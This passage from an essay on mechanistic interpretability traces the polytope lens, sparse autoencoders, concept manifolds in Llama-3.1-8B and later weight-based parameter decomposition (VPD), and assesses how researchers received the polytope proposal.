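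The second experiment tested whether the number of active elements could adapt to the concept. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK brought the reconstruction error for a cluster below 20% of its variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs stayed below 20% for nearly all the clusters and settings, because they could use more elements for clusters that varied along more dimensions.

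Hindupur and colleagues then trained small two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for SAE elements that matched parts of speech. SpaDE's best elements again had an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. They also trained SAEs with 200 elements on the activations that DINOv2, a vision model, produced for photographs in ten classes. SpaDE had the best-matching elements for every class and perfect matches for four, including French horns and gas pumps.

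These results support the claim that position and scale matter, and that a dictionary of directions can therefore miss concepts. They are much weaker evidence about which method is best for language models. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only concepts that exclude one another. A point belongs to one cluster and a word has one part of speech, so a method with one active element could in principle do well on all of these tests. The tests did not cover cases like a duck on a sunny day, where both concepts are present. SpaDE also sometimes split one concept among several elements.

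### Concepts that form curves

The values of a concept such as temperature vary smoothly, and the activations that represent them may form a curve. The concept doesn't fit easily into either scheme, because a curve is neither a single direction nor a compact cluster. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such shapes, which they call manifolds, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as a day, an age or a colour, and recorded the activations at layer 19. The days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape seems to affect what the model does.

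An SAE could represent the loop of days in three ways:

- **Capture:** the same few elements are active for every day, and only their strengths change. Together they span the space that contains the loop.
- **Shattering:** each element covers a small stretch of the loop, so one might stand for Monday and another for Tuesday.
- **Dilution:** many elements cover overlapping stretches of different lengths, and no small group is enough by itself.

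Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a space of 128 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 elements. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four elements were active. They shattered the shapes when fewer were active and diluted them when more were.

They then trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had eight or sixteen times as many elements as the activation vectors have entries, with 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each concept, they added elements one at a time, choosing the most useful first, and measured how much of the concept's shape the chosen elements could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more elements than dimensions in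 the shape, which showed that the SAEs had diluted the shapes across many elements. For the concept of years, some elements responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the study, uses temperature as an example. An element labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and an element for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the two elements belong to one scale. Goodfire, an interpretability company that employs much of the team, is developing alternatives to SAEs, so it has some stake in the finding.

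Bhalla and colleagues argue that these shapes could explain several known problems with SAEs. Two training runs may divide the same loop at different places, which would make their elements look unrelated even though both sets describe the loop equally well. Strengthening one element may push the activation off the curve instead of along it. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments on Llama, which show how SAEs divide the shapes, do not show that this division causes the problems.

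To find shapes that nobody had specified beforehand, the team looked at which elements tend to be active together. They recorded each element's state as sᵢ = 1 if it was active and −1 if it wasn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each combination of states a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum covers every pair of elements. The number hᵢ accounts for how often element i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining tendency of i and j to agree. For two elements with both h values at zero, J = 1 makes agreement about 7.4 times as likely as disagreement, and J = −1 makes disagreement 7.4 times as likely. A strongly negative value is also informative, because elements for Monday and Tuesday might belong to the same loop but rarely be active together.

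On three known concepts, these values and a simpler measure of joint activity sorted the elements into the right groups more clearly than the angles between them did. The method also found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without being given those concepts. Another group, which was new to the team, seems to represent degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because elements with mixed roles blur the groups.

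This comes close to Sharkey's suggestion of looking for structure in on-off patterns, but the patterns belong to an SAE's elements, which are already fairly readable, rather than to the network's neurons. The result also partly supports Black and colleagues, who predicted that directions would often be valid only within a local range. An SAE element that covers only the cold end of the temperature scale is such a direction. But the SAE's encoder and the shape of the concept determine the limits of that range, and the study doesn't tie those limits to places where the network's own neurons switch on or off. Clustering wouldn't recover the temperature scale either, because it would put all temperatures under one label or divide them among several labels with no stated order.

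### Scores on the three tests

Scoring the four candidates takes some judgement, especially on constancy of meaning, because most of the evidence comes from people or models labelling examples. Polytope clusters lack a control with random boundaries, and SAEs have a similar problem. Budd and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automated interpretability ratings of the elements were very similar to those for trained models. A readable element therefore doesn't prove that the network learned or uses the feature.

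| Unit | Keeps its meaning | Respects the network's nonlinear computation | Combines into short descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Poor: many respond to several unrelated things | Good: each has its own threshold | Poor: easy to count, but the ambiguities multiply |
| Directions | Fair: most of the 64 found in GPT-2 Small seemed to have one meaning, but their effects can differ between polytopes | Poor: a direction includes no thresholds | Good: directions add |
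| Polytope groups | Fair: most clusters seemed to have one meaning, but random boundaries might do as well | Good for small groups, worse as they grow: the map is exact only within one polytope | Poor: each input has one label, and regions don't add |
| SAE elements | Fair: many are readable, but several may share one curved concept | Poor: the thresholds belong to the SAE; a transcoder does better by imitating the layer's map | Good: 1,000 elements, three at a time, give 166,167,000 combinations |

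## How interpretability researchers received the proposal

In 2022, Black and colleagues traced the idea of regions in a ReLU network to Nair and Hinton, who described them in 2010. Mathematicians had since written a good deal about these regions, but Black and colleagues thought that most interpretability researchers, especially those working on language models, had not noticed this work.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives "we're not sure" as its short answer to whether the proposal's gains are worth its costs. It suggests that polytopes describe a network more completely, but it offers no way to turn that description into separate features that people could understand one at a time. The paper version, released in November 2022, kept the warning about the costs.

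### The turn to sparse autoencoders

In mid-December 2022, about twelve weeks after the polytope post, three of its eleven authors, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They started from Anthropic's recent evidence that networks hold features in superposition. They used a different method, sparse dictionary learning, because they needed to find more features than a layer has dimensions.

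Their December post does not mention polytopes. In September, they had called a dictionary of features crucial but insufficient, and had suggested combining it with polytopes. The December work is consistent with the dictionary part of that plan, but they did not describe it that way or explain why they left out polytopes.

The main experiment used artificial activation vectors. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge drew a random set of directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made each vector by adding up a few of them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors and looked for the learned dictionary element closest to each true direction. The match was nearly perfect across an almost tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and it stayed good when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised them, because an autoencoder could have reconstructed the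 vectors well without finding the directions that produced them.

The experiment showed that the method can find directions where they exist, but not that real networks use them. The results from a small six-layer language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different elements, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found the model's features. They listed several possible explanations, including that a distribution over directions might represent a feature better than a single direction.

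They also estimated, very tentatively, that the model's 256-dimensional activations held more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. If so, they worried that extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model, so they were also considering models built without superposition. Sharkey later commented that he regretted publishing the estimate because people had read too much into it.

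### Why others followed

Other researchers quickly reproduced both the toy experiment and the one on a small transformer, reporting their results in forum posts by mid-June 2023. Two larger studies followed that autumn, one from a team that Sharkey supervised and the other, *Towards Monosemanticity*, from Anthropic.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), the first team, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, gave the same motivation as the December post. According to automated ratings, their dictionary elements were on average easier to interpret than neurons or the directions that other decomposition methods found. In 2024, Anthropic used its Golden Gate Bridge element to demonstrate the method in a way that non-specialists could understand.

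Researchers gave superposition as their reason for using sparse autoencoders, but convenience probably influenced the choice too. The autoencoder has a single hidden layer and trains like any other network. Researchers can test it on data with known features, rate its elements one by one, and strengthen an element to see what the model does. Polytope clustering had no comparable toy problem, and researchers can't strengthen a region. One reader also found the clustering algorithm unbearably slow on GPT-2 Small's token vectors.

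Sharkey later guessed that the December post had brought forward progress on what he called the "Anthropic/superposition" agenda by 0.1 to 4 months. He expected sparse autoencoders to remain central for the foreseeable future, but said that they probably didn't find the features that matter most to the network's own computation, and that they didn't summarize how features interact. The second complaint resembles the one he and his colleagues had made about dictionaries in the polytope paper.

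By January 2025, sparse autoencoders were well known and had drawn published criticism. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) calls them a popular approach and cites the December 2022 post first among its sources for them.

### Polytopes in a 2025 review

The most complete published assessment of the state of the field is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups. Its first author, Sharkey, also co-wrote the polytope paper, so its discussion of that paper is not independent.

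Sharkey and colleagues cite the polytope paper for the claim that networks could use highly nonlinear representations, which few would dispute. They also cite it, along with a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues, for the claim that the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, is false for some models.

The polytope paper does not establish the second claim, because Black and colleagues did not identify a concept that a network represents without giving it a direction. Their scaling experiment is consistent with every concept having a direction that works over the normal range of activations.

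The review also considers theories of why networks generalise, including spline theory, the mathematics behind the polytope proposal. Sharkey and colleagues write that these theories either have not yet produced mathematical objects that are easy to use for interpretability or have not been successfully linked to interpretability methods. They cite Balestriero and Baraniuk here but not the polytope paper, although Black and colleagues, including Sharkey, had tried to make this link. They say that connecting the theory to interpretability would be significant progress, and they do not call the theory mistaken.

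The review also lists eight objections to dictionary learning, the method that most of the field had adopted. When researchers replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary elements, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Larger and sparser dictionaries reduce such errors, but at the extreme each input would have its own element, which would explain nothing. The elements also depend on the training data. For example, autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally had no good element for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did.

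Another objection is that dictionaries assume linear representation in nonlinear models. In 2022, Black and colleagues had made much the same complaint about directions, so researchers held on to the concern longer than to the solution Black and colleagues proposed. Sharkey and colleagues concluded that the right way to divide a network into basic units was still an open question.

### From activations to weights

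Another of the eight objections was that dictionaries describe the activations entering and leaving a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. Sharkey, Braun and Lucius Bushnaq were already working on an alternative. In January 2025, with two colleagues, they introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Stochastic parameter decomposition followed in June. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a successor called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) to the whole of a small language model with 67 million parameters.

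In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga writes that Sharkey's group gave up on sparse autoencoders because of its theoretical beliefs about the nature of concepts in transformers. Bushnaq and colleagues, from that group, give a more specific explanation. They object that transcoders and similar methods imitate a network with functions of a different form, which are hard to relate to the parameters and nonlinearities that the network computes with. This makes it difficult to edit the weights predictably, or to know how the network will behave on data unlike the data studied. In 2022, Black and colleagues had wanted to use polytopes for a similar purpose, to mark where a direction stops being reliable.

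VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has rank one, with a row Vᵀ that determines what it reads from the incoming activations and a column U that determines what it writes to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For every token, a second network estimates the importance g of each piece, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the language model's output. A piece with an importance of 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, while a piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is. Another penalty keeps the importances low, so that only a few pieces are needed for each token.

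The stochastic version chose the fractions at random. VPD also uses an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both does no harm, but removing only one does, so both have to count as important.

This strict rule guards against a trivial solution. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every training input, each giving the right output for that input, and call these the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would be a giant lookup table. It would fail their test, because removing only some of the pieces invented for one input would disrupt the output for others. An explanation that passes the test for two inputs separately should still work when the pieces for both are combined. Polytopes lack this property, because adding the affine maps of two polytopes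 doesn't give a map that works for both.

In the language model, VPD found about 10,000 pieces that were ever used, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Keeping only those with an importance above 0 raised the prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was also vulnerable to an adversarial search for damaging combinations of pieces. The KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Some pieces that seemed unimportant could therefore change the output drastically in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable.

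### Thresholds again

Bushnaq and colleagues connect this work to nonlinearity. They say researchers have learned a lot about representations inside networks but little about how parameters and nonlinearities compute with them. To explain why a network doesn't use all its parameters on every input, they give the example of a ReLU neuron that is off and so doesn't affect later layers.

That example comes close to an activation pattern. Take a ReLU layer without biases, and let each neuron's incoming weights be one piece. If a neuron is off, shrinking its weights can't turn it on, so its piece can be removed. All the pieces that matter for an input then belong to neurons with a 1 in that input's activation pattern. VPD differs because it learns its pieces, which can spread across many neurons, and also discards active pieces that don't affect the output. The language model also uses GELU, so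 it has no exact on-off pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues also met a problem during development that recalls the polytope paper. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activations had a strongly positive or strongly negative dot product with the row V. A single direction thus had different meanings in different ranges, a kind of split that Black and colleagues' first prediction suggests might occur. The team suspected that the method was merging separate mechanisms and added a penalty to encourage such pieces to divide.

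Black and colleagues had feared that every combination of features would interact with a network's thresholds in its own way, and that concern also remains. Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure this by estimating how much each piece affects the way neurons respond to the others. In the first layer, most pairs interacted weakly, and many of the strong interactions were between pieces that belonged together or involved a few pieces that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions. The team found the results encouraging but far from definitive, partly because the measure doesn't show whether an interaction affects the model's output.

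Nonlinearity is a concern in both the 2022 polytope paper and the 2026 paper, and Sharkey and Braun worked on both. However, the later paper is not presented as a continuation. Its 73 references include *Toy Models of Superposition* and the December 2022 post on sparse autoencoders, but not the polytope paper.

### Refuted or left untested

Black and colleagues' results were evidence against the strong version of the polytope view. Their actual proposal, that groups of polytopes are the units of meaning, has not had a comparable test. They did not report a control with random boundaries or the test on a single polysemantic direction that a commenter asked about.

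Later researchers have mostly used activation patterns for other purposes. Shinkle and Heimersheim counted switching neurons to study plateaus in GPT-2 Large, Cheng and colleagues grouped patterns to build simpler models, and Göring and colleagues examined in *The Sign Code* how well patterns predict a classifier's output. These studies are relevant to parts of the argument, but none of them compared polytope groups with directions as units of meaning. Even the critique *On polytopes* does not rule out a statistical version of the idea.

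The 2025 review uses the proposal as evidence against a strong form of the rival view but doesn't treat it as a method in current use. The 2026 paper doesn't mention it. Researchers therefore seem much more likely to have left the idea largely untested than to have tested and refuted it. Their neglect is some evidence that they found polytopes too hard to work with, as Black and colleagues had feared, but it is very weak evidence about whether networks organise meaning into polytopes.
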